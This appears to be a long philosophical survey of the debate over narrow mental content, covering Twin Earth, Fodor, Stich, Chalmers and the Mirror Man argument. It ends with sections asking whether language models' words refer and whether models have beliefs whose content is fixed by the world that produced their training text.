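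They also reject the first premise. Suppose a woman with a dangerous allergy to mint has to choose a sweet quickly. She knows that the orange ones contain no mint but do contain cholesterol, which she would rather avoid. She thinks each green one has a 10 per cent chance of containing mint and a 10 per cent chance of containing cholesterol. If these chances are independent, the probability that a green sweet contains neither is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. She therefore believes that she would probably choose a green one if she knew all the facts. It is still rational for her to take an orange one, because a mistake about mint could kill her. The example also counts against the weaker version of the premise in Fodor's footnote, according to which the strength of a preference should match one's confidence that one would keep it if one knew all the facts.

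Fodor was right that rational actions do not usually succeed by luck, but Aydede and Robbins can explain this without treating Oedipus as an exception. Rational people act on beliefs they have good reasons for, and such beliefs are usually true, so their actions usually succeed. On this account, their actions will also sometimes fail, and a psychology with narrow content can explain those failures too.

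Fodor's alternative was to explain what Oedipus does by the different forms of his two representations of Jocasta, without mentioning any difference in content. This would fit his view that mental processes respond only to form, but it is close to what Stich had recommended for the whole of psychology. Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, objects more generally that Fodor's later theory deprives content of the causal role it was supposed to have. We ordinarily explain Oedipus's behaviour by what he believes about Jocasta. Aydede and Robbins take the success of such explanations as a sign that there must be a workable notion of narrow content, though they do not say what it is.

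## Whether narrow content is really content

Even if twins must share something that explains why they act alike, it may not be content. They share their brain states, for example, and a brain state in itself is neither true nor false. Stich thought psychologists could describe everything twins share in terms of form. Defenders of narrow content have to show that what the twins share also includes a way the world is according to them, and critics have given several reasons to doubt this.

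### Putting it into words

It is hard to say what Oscar and his twin both believe when each thinks "water is wet". They don't both believe that water is wet, since the twin has no beliefs about water, or that XYZ is wet, since Oscar has no beliefs about XYZ. Other sentences don't express the shared belief either if their words also have wide content. Fodor admitted in *Psychosemantics* that narrow content seemed "radically inexpressible". This would be a problem for psychologists, who can't state laws about contents they can't specify.

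Fodor replied that we can identify a narrow content by mentioning a sentence, without using the sentence to express that content. For example, we can say that the twins share the thought that each would express with the words "Water is wet".

Stich thought that Fodor had understated his case, and suggested a notation that uses square brackets. If T is a thought, then

**T has the narrow content [p] ↔ T, or the matching thought of some duplicate of the thinker, has the wide content that p**

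So Oscar and his twin both believe [water is wet], and a psychologist can put this into a law. In this notation, one thought sometimes has two labels. Stich imagined a man in the south of a country who believes that pots are usually made of aluminium, and his duplicate in the north, where people use the word "aluminium" for molybdenum. Each man's belief has the narrow contents [pots are usually made of aluminium] and [pots are usually made of molybdenum], and Stich saw nothing wrong with this.

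A more serious problem is that any two thoughts with the same wide content also get the same bracketed content. Oscar and an expert chemist both believe that water is wet, so both believe [water is wet], although narrow content was supposed to distinguish their ways of thinking about water. Stich used a similar case to argue against narrow content itself. If a friend had told Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would have believed it, and so would Stich if he had been told the same thing. But many sights and sounds that would lead Stich to that belief could not have led Keller to it. He concluded that sorting thoughts by narrow content is too coarse for psychology.

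Kenneth Taylor answered that Fodor's official definition need not have this result. Keller's thought and Stich's might have different wide contents in some contexts, and then Fodor's function from contexts to truth conditions would differ between them. If so, Stich's brackets express something coarser than Fodor's narrow content, and narrow content remains hard to put into words. This difficulty seems more of an inconvenience than a reason to deny that narrow content is content. We can't say exactly what Lorenz's goslings believed about him either, and few people conclude from this alone that they believed nothing.

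### What would make it true

Fodor's function is not itself true or false, as he accepted. But an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that it contains enough information to construct a truth condition that twins share.

Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water". Here are three ways his world might be. In world 1, the lakes from which he learned about water contain XYZ, and so does the beaker. In world 2, the lakes and the beaker both contain H₂O. In world 3, the lakes contain H₂O but the beaker contains sulphuric acid. Each row of the table gives the wide content his thought has if he formed it in one of these worlds, by listing the worlds in which that content is true.

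| Where Oscar formed the thought | In world 1 | In world 2 | In world 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | **true** | false | false |
| World 2 | false | **true** | false |
| World 3 | false | **true** | **false** |

Fodor's narrow content is the whole table. Oscar, who knows no chemistry, can't tell which row is his, but he can tell that he is right if he is in world 1 or world 2 and wrong if he is in world 3. These truth values lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and make up Stalnaker's diagonal proposition. This proposition is true in some worlds and false in others, so it is a truth condition, and Oscar's twin shares it. In the thinker's own world, it has the same truth value as the wide content, because both take their value from the same cell.

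The right description can give the same results. If Oscar thinks of water as the liquid that fills the lakes around him, his belief is true in worlds 1 and 2 and false in world 3. If he thinks of it only as a clear, odourless liquid, his belief is true even of the acid. Chalmers's epistemic intension gives the same values as the diagonal here. Only Block's conceptual roles have no truth condition.

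So a philosopher can define truth conditions that twins share, but it is harder to show that these conditions belong to the twins' thoughts and are not just something the philosopher has constructed from a table.

### Whether anyone but a twin could share it

Block held that a thought's conceptual role determines its narrow content. Suppose that this role includes every inference the thought takes part in. When a woman learns that tigers can swim, she begins to infer that a river will not keep a tiger out. This changes the role of her concept of a tiger, as well as the roles of her concepts of swimming and rivers. The content of her belief that tigers have stripes therefore changes too, even though she has learned nothing about stripes. Philosophers call this consequence holism. It would mean that hardly any two people share a belief, since any two people disagree about something.

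According to Jacob, Fodor rejected holism because he thought it threatened the idea that psychologists explain behaviour by laws, and because he thought it led to relativism, which he found deeply offensive. The threat to laws is that a law about people who believe that it will rain is of little use if only one person has ever had that belief. Twins would still share all their contents, because their concepts have the same roles, but a psychology that applied only to twins would not be useful.

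Block replied that similar contents may be good enough. Most people's concepts of a tiger have largely overlapping roles, and a law might hold approximately for all of them. Fodor and Ernest Lepore later objected that this assumes what it has to explain. To find that two people both infer "striped" from "tiger", we must already know that they share the concept of being striped, and that concept's content depends on its role too. A defender of similarity could instead compare the whole pattern of connections between what people see and what they do. That would work best for people with similar senses, so it would not work very well for comparing Helen Keller with Stich.

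Another reply is that only some inferences fix a content. This is plausible for logical words such as "if" and "and", because a short list of inferences seems to be enough, but there is no such list for "tiger". We might include the inference to "animal" and leave out the inference to "dangerous", but W. V. Quine argued that no principled line separates inferences that hold because of meaning from those that reflect well-known facts. Burge's patient illustrates the difficulty. If the inference from "arthritis" to "disease of the joints" helps fix the concept, the patient lacks the concept, as Crane would say. If it doesn't, we can't use even a dictionary definition to decide which inferences matter.

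Chalmers's account avoids most of the difficulty raised by holism. Someone who thinks that tigers can swim and someone who thinks they can't may still agree about what to conclude from a full description of a scenario. If the scenario contains striped cats of the right kind swimming across rivers, both should conclude that tigers can swim there. So their disagreement about which scenario is actual doesn't affect the content of "tigers can swim". Holism is therefore mainly a problem for theories that base content on the inferences people actually make.

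### What stays the same between contexts

It is easy to define a function from contexts to something. Any pebble determines a function from coastlines to how far the pebble would be from the nearest lighthouse if someone placed it there, but this function is not a content of the pebble. Defenders of Fodor's account therefore need to explain why a particular function belongs to a particular belief. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that the likely explanations all fail.

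To find the function for Oscar's belief that water is wet, we have to consider the same belief in other contexts. Suppose the belief is a sentence S in an inner language. Like any sentence, S could mean something else in another language, such as that dogs have fur. We then have to decide what must stay the same for a context to count as containing Oscar's belief.

| What stays the same | A world with furry dogs and no watery liquid, where S means that dogs have fur | Twin Earth | Difficulty |
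|---|---|---|---|
| The form of S | true | true | The belief that water is wet comes out true where nothing is like water |
| The wide content of S | not true | not true | The twins no longer share the content |
| The narrow content of S | excluded | true | We need to know the narrow content already |
| The thinker's whole internal state | excluded | true | Only exact duplicates share the content |

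Stalnaker had made the point about form in 1990, in a passage that *Some proposals for understanding narrow content* (2004) quotes. The sounds we use to say that water is the best drink for quenching thirst could be used in another community to ask about the next bus to the zoo. The same sounds would not have the same content, wide or narrow. These course notes also explain the problem in the last row, which is that a theory that allows no variation inside the thinker can't explain what ordinary people with different brains have in common.

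A defender might require S to keep its conceptual role. This would include Twin Earth but exclude the community that uses S for the fur of dogs, because that community would draw different inferences from S. The requirement isn't circular if we can describe the role without mentioning content, as Block hoped in 1986. But it makes narrow content depend on conceptual role again, and so brings back the question of which inferences matter.

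Chalmers has a better reply. His scenarios need not contain the thought he is evaluating, so nothing in them has to count as the same thought. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, we still have to identify the belief we are asking about, and it is unclear whether Oscar's belief that water is wet is a separate state from his belief that water forms droplets. Some critics also doubt that we can describe every scenario in words without wide content.

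### Mirror Man

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2018), in *Truth-conditionality*, a chapter of their book *Narrow Content*, presented a more general argument, which doesn't depend on whether narrow content is a description, a role or a function of some other kind. They define a content as anything that determines a truth value relative to certain circumstances, which may include a possible world, a thinker and a time. An assignment of contents to thoughts is narrow if it depends only on what a thought is like and how it relates to the rest of its thinker's inner life. These features must be qualitative, like being square, rather than involve a particular individual, like being this very square.

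They agree that narrow assignments exist. One could assign every thought the content that 2 + 2 = 4, which would be narrow but useless. They therefore ask whether a narrow assignment can at least get the truth values of thoughts right. If Q(t) stands for the qualitative features of a thought t, C(t) for its content and i(t) for the circumstances in which it occurs, they require that

**Q(t₁) = Q(t₂) → C(t₁) = C(t₂)**

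**t is true ↔ C(t) is true relative to i(t)**

The argument then proceeds by cases.

1. If two thoughts have the same qualitative features and occur in the same circumstances, they must have the same truth value. This follows from the two requirements.
2. Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices in one world, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Varnsen is right, but his duplicate is in room 251. So the circumstances must include the thinker as well as the world.
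3. Loop Lady's inner life repeats itself exactly, over and over. A thought of hers may be true in one cycle, while the matching thought in another cycle is false. So the circumstances must also include the time.
4. Mirror Man has two thoughts at one time that match in every qualitative respect, and one is true while the other is false.
5. So the circumstances must include something more unusual than a world, a thinker and a time, or else narrow content can't get the truth values right.

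Mirror Man is perfectly symmetrical, including the two halves of his brain. On his left is a man called Kit, and on his right is a wax figure that looks exactly like Kit. He thinks "Kit is human" with each half of his brain. The thought connected with the man is true and the one connected with the wax figure is false, although inside Mirror Man they differ only in which side they are on.

The first two cases aren't a problem for Lewis, who already held that people believe things about themselves and the present time. The Mirror Man case is harder for him to explain. Mirror Man believes both "Kit is human" thoughts at once, so they can't differ by ascribing different properties to different people or at different times.

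Some internalists reject the example. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*, suggests that narrow content might depend on a thought's qualitative features and on which side of the thinker it is. The thought's side is not a purely qualitative fact, but including it makes thought depend on the environment far less than Putnam and Burge claimed. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne can answer with a different symmetry, such as a spherical creature whose parts match when it rotates. Hattiangadi's *In Defence of Narrow Content* (2019) calls the argument a powerful challenge to some influential forms of internalism. Hattiangadi suggested that the two halves of the brain are in effect two thinkers, but this reply doesn't cover some similar cases.

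Jackson and Stoljar (2021), in *Reflections on Mirror Man*, distinguish five ways of interpreting the Mirror Man case and argue that internalism survives all of them. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, also rejects the argument from this case, although she had argued in 2007 that there is no viable notion of narrow content. She thinks the argument fails because it does not distinguish indexical thoughts, such as those involving "I" or "that", from others. Her criticism fits the version in Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's *Précis of narrow content* (2020), where Mirror Man thinks "That is human", but it is less clear that it fits the version with the name "Kit".

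### Truth relative to a thought

An internalist who accepts the example can add the thought itself to the circumstances in which a content is evaluated as true or false. Both of Mirror Man's thoughts might then have the content that the cause of this very thought is human, which is true relative to the thought on the left and false relative to the one on the right. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call this view thought-relativism. They object that it makes assigning narrow content too easy, because every thought could then be given the same content, one that is true relative to all true thoughts and false relative to all false ones.

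Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, reply that internalists claimed thinkers really represent the world in the ways narrow contents specify, not merely that some suitable assignment of contents exists. Nobody represents the all-purpose content just described, so it is not a rival to the contents internalists had in mind. The reply describes fairly what internalists meant, and it also applies to the pebble's function. But it doesn't help us find out which content a thinker represents.

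Chalmers, in his 2018 review of *Narrow Content*, was less troubled by a view's being guaranteed against counterexamples than by its difficulty with combined thoughts. Suppose Mirror Man thinks "Kit is human and Kit is not", using his left-hand concept first and his right-hand concept second. His thought is true. But if the two concepts have the same content, and the content of the whole depends only on the contents of its parts and how they fit together, it is hard to see how his thought could differ from a contradiction.

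Chalmers preferred to let particular experiences help fix content. On this view, Mirror Man's left-hand thought is about whatever causes one experience, and his right-hand thought is about whatever causes another. The experiences are exactly alike but separate, so the thoughts can have different contents. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call such content "quasi-narrow" and suspect the idea is too weak to be of much interest. Chalmers replied that it is "internalist enough to be interesting", because neither external objects nor other speakers help to determine it.

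Chalmers supported this with a variation on their example. A symmetrical thinker in a symmetrical galaxy thinks of each of two matching people that this person is being observed. Someone outside the galaxy is observing only one of them. By the same reasoning as before, the contents of the two thoughts can't depend only on the qualitative features of the galaxy. But it would be absurd to conclude that they depend on something outside it. They differ because they are about two different people, both inside the galaxy. He concluded that Mirror Man shows that content depends on particular things, but not whether those things are inside or outside the thinker.

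This defends internalism convincingly, but it gives up something that narrow content was meant to provide. Oscar's experiences are not his twin's, so if particular experiences fix content, the twins' contents differ too. The twins still share the pattern "the cause of a certain experience is so and so", but like the meaning of "I'm ill", it is true or false only once we specify whose experience is in question. The Mirror Man case makes it hard for an internalist to hold that twins share contents that are true or false absolutely. Either the truth of the contents is relative to a thinker, a thought or an experience, or twins need not share them.

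Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne also raised a problem about the thought "Derek Parfit is popular if and only if Derek Parfit is popular". We can know it is true without investigating anything. But the name occurs twice, and if each occurrence gets its content from its own causes, the two might refer to different people, as Mirror Man's two concepts do. Chalmers suggested that both occurrences belong to a single inner word, whose content is whatever causes uses of that word. On his view, Mirror Man has two inner words that happen to look alike.

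Another way to avoid the problem is to assign content to the whole thinker instead of to individual thoughts, much as Dennett did with notional worlds. Jerzak points out that Stalnaker would not accept that Mirror Man has a separate thought in each half of his brain, because Stalnaker doubted that we can pick out a belief apart from its content. In a later reply to Alex Byrne, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne acknowledged that Mirror Man would be no threat on one version of this approach. But the approach offers little to a realist like Fodor, who wanted to explain why Oscar reached for a glass by citing particular beliefs and desires.

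### Between narrow and wide

The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, whose latest references are from 2021, calls narrow content highly controversial and leaves open whether *Narrow Content* will end the discussion or revive it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, newer accounts of narrow content, such as those of Chalmers and Segal, may escape the usual objections. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers still held that all mental states have both narrow and wide content, but granted that the most popular theories make content depend on the environment. He also mentioned the compromise of using facts about a thinker's surroundings where they are available and "relatively narrow contents" where they are not.

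The idea that narrowness comes in degrees has received little attention. In the encyclopedia's example, Oscar believes both that water is wet and that the colourless, odourless liquid called "water" is wet. His twin shares only the second belief, so its content is narrower. It isn't completely narrow, because a duplicate on the planet where "liquid" means fine sand would not share it. In general, one content is narrower than another if a duplicate would have to be in stranger surroundings to lack it. Completely narrow content would then be an ideal limit, like perfect flatness, and the notion could be useful even if no belief reached it.

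Relatively narrow contents avoid two of the objections, since we can state them in ordinary English and they have ordinary truth conditions. They don't satisfy Stich's principle of autonomy, which covers every possible replica, but a psychologist explaining why people drink when they are thirsty doesn't need to account for replicas on planets where "liquid" means sand.

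## Whether a language model's attitudes are fixed by the world that produced its text

Language models can be twins too. As an illustration, suppose that engineers on Earth and on Twin Earth, where the lakes hold XYZ instead of H₂O, each train a model on everything that people on their planet had written by 1750. As in Putnam's story, nobody knew the chemistry yet, so the two collections of text match word for word. The engineers use the same program and the same random starting weights, and feed in the texts in the same order. Training is a calculation, so it gives the same result on both planets. If C(p) is the training corpus on planet p and W(p) is the set of weights that results, then

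**C(Earth) = C(Twin Earth) → W(Earth) = W(Twin Earth)**

In the Twin Earth example, the training corpus has to stop before modern chemistry, because later texts on Earth mention H₂O and later texts on Twin Earth mention XYZ, so the models' weights would differ too. An example that uses a proper name needs no cut-off. A second planet could duplicate Earth exactly, including its chemistry, with its own Anna Holt, a different woman who wrote the same poems as ours. The two planets' corpora could run up to the present day and still be identical, although they describe two different poets.

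Both 1750 models produce the sentence "water quenches thirst". If externalism applies to them as it does to people, the first model's sentence is about H₂O and the second's is about XYZ, although nobody could tell the models apart by examining their weights or answers. The difference would come from the source world, the actual world whose people and things shaped the training corpus.

The nearest published example comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly learn the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on our texts. They use the example to argue that a model's outputs have no meaning of their own.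 An externalist would say that the outputs mean whatever the words meant in the training texts.

### Inheriting reference from the text

Someone might doubt that the world that produced a model's text fixes its attitudes, because a model that learns only from text has never seen or tasted water. It receives only strings of symbols, and the form of a symbol doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the strings also have histories that connect them to their referents.

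In their main example, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends a text message with the same words. He has read only one sentence about Peano, and it wrongly credited Peano with Gödel's proof. Even so, Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has never encountered him and has no substantive true beliefs about him.
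2. So reference doesn't require such encounters or beliefs. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.
3. A model trained on the sentence that Luke read gets the name from the same community.
4. So if the model counts as part of that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's ordinary-seeming conversation counts in favour of its being part of our linguistic community, and that the obvious reasons for denying this are weak, though they do not claim to have shown that it is. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen that shows text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would presumably say that he was referring to Peano. The example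 is a good answer to anyone who thinks that reference requires the senses. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out of the chamber, and a sceptic can say that his words refer because he means something by them.

Kripke's own account gives the sceptic some support. He thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that language models have no mental states and so no intentions, but argues that their words refer anyway.

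Koch separates learning a name from using it later. People usually use names without thinking about whom they got them from, so later use requires only that the speaker not intend to use the name differently. A model without intentions meets this condition automatically. When a speaker first learns a name, something has to ensure that her future use will match earlier use. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that training does it in a model by adjusting the weights until the model uses words as its texts do. He extends the argument to words for kinds, including "water", "money" and "point guard".

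Koch says models are built so that deviations like the aardvark case cannot occur. That seems too strong, since a chatbot might suggest "Napoleon" to someone who asks what to call an aardvark. But people in the training texts also rename things, and the model's other uses of the name would still follow the usual pattern.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* raises a more basic objection, that training a model on people's writing does not pass on what the writers were referring to. Training uses the writing only as data about which words follow which. The paper compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, where what Kant and Ayer meant makes no difference to the count. On this view, a model's words refer because its designers intended it to give true answers and succeeded. A thermostat can likewise display a true statement about the temperature without having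 any intentions.

The comparison with counting is not quite fair to Koch. A count of "and" discards nearly everything about the texts, whereas a trained model retains much about how people use each name. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) also point out an awkward consequence of the alternative in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*. Suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot and another team builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's text were meaningful.

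Lederman and Mahowald start their own account with an example in which a page of a biography falls into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because the copy's meaning derives from the original, and the copier needs no beliefs or intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute a similar idea of derived meaning to Pepp, who also thinks models can borrow reference without having intentions.

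Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so they are not simply copying. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that picks single words from a corpus at random. Each word might keep its reference, but if the program printed "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke and not a statement. By contrast, a program that swaps one name for another in an existing sentence might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

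Preserving grammar is not always enough to make a new sentence meaningful. For example, "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that a model's new sentences are meaningful because the model is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

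Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English* against this. We can change what all the words mean without changing the model's weights, so they conclude that the model responds to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also print the same marks whether the original was in English or English*, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. If a copy can inherit its meaning without the machine responding to that meaning, the example doesn't show that a model's words can't inherit theirs in the same way. The example is more of a problem for new sentences, where Lederman and Mahowald need the model to respond to something that holds the words together.

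In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that externalists need to adapt their theories before applying them to machines. Their example is SmartCredit, a neural network that gives Lucie a credit score of 550, which leads her bank to refuse her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" a statement about her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever think the answer depends on how the network is related to people and things outside it, and that searching its calculations for the answer is like examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable.

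Existing theories describe these relations in terms that suit humans, such as evolutionary history, so Cappelen and Dever try to remove whatever is peculiar to humans. They adapt, among others, Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. In their version for machines, a name refers to the main source of the relevant information in the training data. Koch makes a similar change, taking the information to be statistics about the words that surround the name. On either version, "water" would refer to different liquids in the two 1750 models, because H₂O was the main source of what people wrote about water on Earth and XYZ was the main source on Twin Earth.

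### Whether a word's history is enough

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history cannot by itself explain what the word refers to. He relies on the idea that an explanation usually tells us why one thing happened rather than another. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, but not all of them do. Even so, if John has paresis and José doesn't, it is informative to learn that only John had untreated syphilis.

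A word's history can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because only H₂O was around when people used the word. It can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since oxygen was present wherever water was and the word has a history with both. Speakers' deference to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water", doesn't fully settle the reference either, because chemists use the word more or less strictly depending on the job. A chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept a mixture of isotopes that would ruin a more sensitive experiment.

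This is a gap in the theory, but it affects people as much as models. If English speakers have somehow settled that "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, a newcomer who borrows the word doesn't need to settle it again. Ostertag can answer that people borrow words by intending to use them as others do, and he doubts that models have such intentions. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if it did have them, or if borrowing didn't require them. The problem about oxygen also doesn't undermine the contrast between the twin models, because whatever makes "water" refer to H₂O rather than one of its ingredients on Earth would presumably make it refer to XYZ rather than one of its ingredients on Twin Earth.

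Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue more broadly that what a word means on a given occasion depends on the speaker's intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and takes her to mean the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, the meaning of "bat" here depends on what Sita had in mind. Similarly, "There is something in the boot" could be about footwear or a car, depending on which variety of English the speaker is using.

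The intention need not be a conscious thought. Sita has two concepts that she expresses with the word "bat", one for the animal and one for the equipment, and it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to speak. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models meet even this condition. A model gives "bat" the same numerical code, and so the same vector, whichever meaning the writer intended. It also has one vector for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. If the main source of that vector is a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would, according to Cappelen and Dever's theory, be talking about the boxer.

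This argument is persuasive only if a word's vector stays the same across contexts. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how each token starts with a generic vector, which every layer of the network then revises using the surrounding tokens. By the later layers, "bat" in a sentence about caves can have a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket, and "Muhammad" in a letter from a bank need not have the same vector as in a boxing report. An externalist could therefore look for the source of the information the model uses on a particular occasion. Whether these differences amount to two concepts is a question about the model's internal states, which researchers can investigate by probing.

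Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has must be about tokens. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy" because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with everything the system does. By the same reasoning, all human beliefs would be about reproduction, since natural selection favors reproductive success.

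Ambiguous words remain a difficulty when context doesn't settle their meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model whose texts come from many communities may belong to all of them, which could leave the reference of its words quite indeterminate. They think the same is true of people on a smaller scale. But Sita can usually say which bat she meant, whereas if a model produced the sentence about the window without any context, there might be no fact about which bat the sentence referred to.

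Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object from the internalist side. They accept that causal histories might explain what names refer to, and perhaps words like "water", but not "democracy" or "love", which they think lead back to concepts instead of things. It is also unclear what "here" could refer to when a model produces it. They also hold that people, rather than words, refer to things. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same data, and Baggio and Murphy place the difference in the reader, who supposes that Luke meant something.

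The first complaint is partly right, although Burge's arguments about "contract" and "sofa" suggest that a community can fix the meaning of many words besides names and natural kind terms. The point about the reader is less convincing. If someone mistook the ants' trail for a message, the ants would still have said nothing, so the difference must be something about Luke. Baggio and Murphy would probably say the difference is his intention to communicate, which is again what Hattiangadi and Schoubye think models lack.

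Baggio and Murphy consider a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled out English sentences. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical importance, however fluent it was. Externalists can agree and even use the example to support their view. If the trails happened to match the 1750 corpus, training on them would produce a third copy of the same weights, but this model's word "water" would refer to nothing.

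### Names that models make up

A model cannot inherit the reference of a name that nobody has used before. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts using the new name. It said that "Marion Starlight" was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody had ever called him that. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it, and describes it using those names. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to be able to do this and based their argument on that assumption.

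They looked for human intentions that could give the new names their reference, but found no satisfactory candidate. The people who gave feedback during training are unlikely to be the source, since a model without such feedback could probably invent names too. The person who wrote the prompt might have meant "Marion Starlight" to refer to whomever the model described, but a random process could have generated the same prompt, and the answer would seem just as meaningful. They thought the reader's understanding was the most promising candidate, but a reader can also understand a sentence the wind wrote in the sand.

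Lederman and Mahowald suggest, more simply, that the model intends the name "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how the model will answer further questions about Starlight. According to interpretationism, which Dennett's predictive strategy inspired, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should take invented names as evidence that models have these attitudes. They add that having beliefs doesn't imply great intelligence, since rabbits and spiders have them too.

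The first example may not require so much. Koch notes that a model could introduce a name by giving a description. If "the French Revolution" and "the Committee of Public Safety" inherit their reference from the corpus, "Marion Starlight" might refer to whoever fits the description. A twin model on a planet with its own French Revolution would then refer to a different man. One could object that introducing a name is an act that only something with intentions can perform.

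The picture is harder to explain in this way because it did not exist when people wrote the corpus. If a model's name for part of the picture refers to anything, its reference depends on the conversation in which the model drew the picture. The same is true of a name that a user mentions for the first time, such as a neighbour's. The world that produced the corpus can therefore fix at most part of what a model's words refer to.

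### From words to attitudes

A photocopy can contain a word that refers to Shakespeare, but the photocopier has no beliefs about him. Someone might therefore accept that a language model's words refer to H₂O but deny that the model believes anything about it. The question of whether a model's words refer and the question of whether it has beliefs get different answers in the literature.

| Source | Do a model's words refer? | Does the model have the relevant attitudes? |
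|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | yes, if it belongs to a linguistic community | left open |
| Koch | yes, for names and many words for kinds | assumed not |
| Cappelen and Dever | an AI system's outputs can | not needed for reference |
| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | yes, because of its designers' intentions | not needed for reference |
| Lederman and Mahowald | yes | some evidence that it does, if interpretationism may be true |
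| Ostertag | not because of their history alone | doubtful |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | no | no |
| Baggio and Murphy | no, because only people refer | no |

Lederman and Mahowald come closest to arguing that models have beliefs, but their argument doesn't show that those beliefs have wide content. The twin models behave identically, so an interpreter could explain both by the same beliefs. To show that their beliefs differ, an externalist could adapt the argument that Dierig gave about Oscar and his twin:

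1. The Earth model sincerely asserts "water quenches thirst", and so does its twin.
2. The first model's word "water" refers to H₂O and the second's refers to XYZ.
3. Anyone who sincerely asserts a sentence believes what it says.
4. So the two models have beliefs with different truth conditions.

The inheritance argument supports only the second premise. The first premise assumes that models can be sincere, which means saying what one believes, so it can't be evidence that they have beliefs. But if there are independent reasons to think a model has beliefs, it is hard to see why externalism should apply to Oscar's beliefs and not to the model's.

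Unlike Oscar, who drinks water and swims in it, a model that learns only from text encounters water only through what people have written. In this respect it is more like Putnam with his elms, or Burge's patient, than like Oscar. The liquid in the lakes affects what the model's words refer to only because it first affected what the writers' words referred to.

### Functions acquired in training

Some philosophers think that a state needs more than the right causes to represent something. Landau and Keren (2026) explain why in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using a problem of Fodor's. Seeing a dog might cause a certain state in someone's brain, and a horse in poor light might sometimes cause the same state. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent dogs or badly lit horses, and nobody could mistake a horse for a dog.

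One solution is that the state represents what it has the function of indicating. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. Similarly, evolution may have given the brain state the function of indicating dogs. When a horse causes the state, it has malfunctioned, as a heart does when it fails to pump.

Predicting text probably cannot give a model's states functions of this kind. If a writer says that the earth is flat, the best prediction of the next word is the one that fits the writer's opinion. A model that predicts this word has done what its training rewards and hasn't made a mistake about the earth. This may be why Patrick Butlin argued in 2021, according to Mandelkern and Linzen, that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models as such.

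In 2023, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued, as Lederman and Mahowald summarise their view, that a model can refer only if some standard connects its use of words to the world. They thought that later training provides such a standard when people rate the model's answers partly by whether they are true, or possibly that a model acquires one when it carries out a task it has had no examples of. Lederman and Mahowald objected that models that have only learned to predict text seem to produce meaningful text too. The two views may be compatible, because a model's sentence could get its meaning from the corpus, as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original, while the model's own states represent nothing until later training gives them a function.

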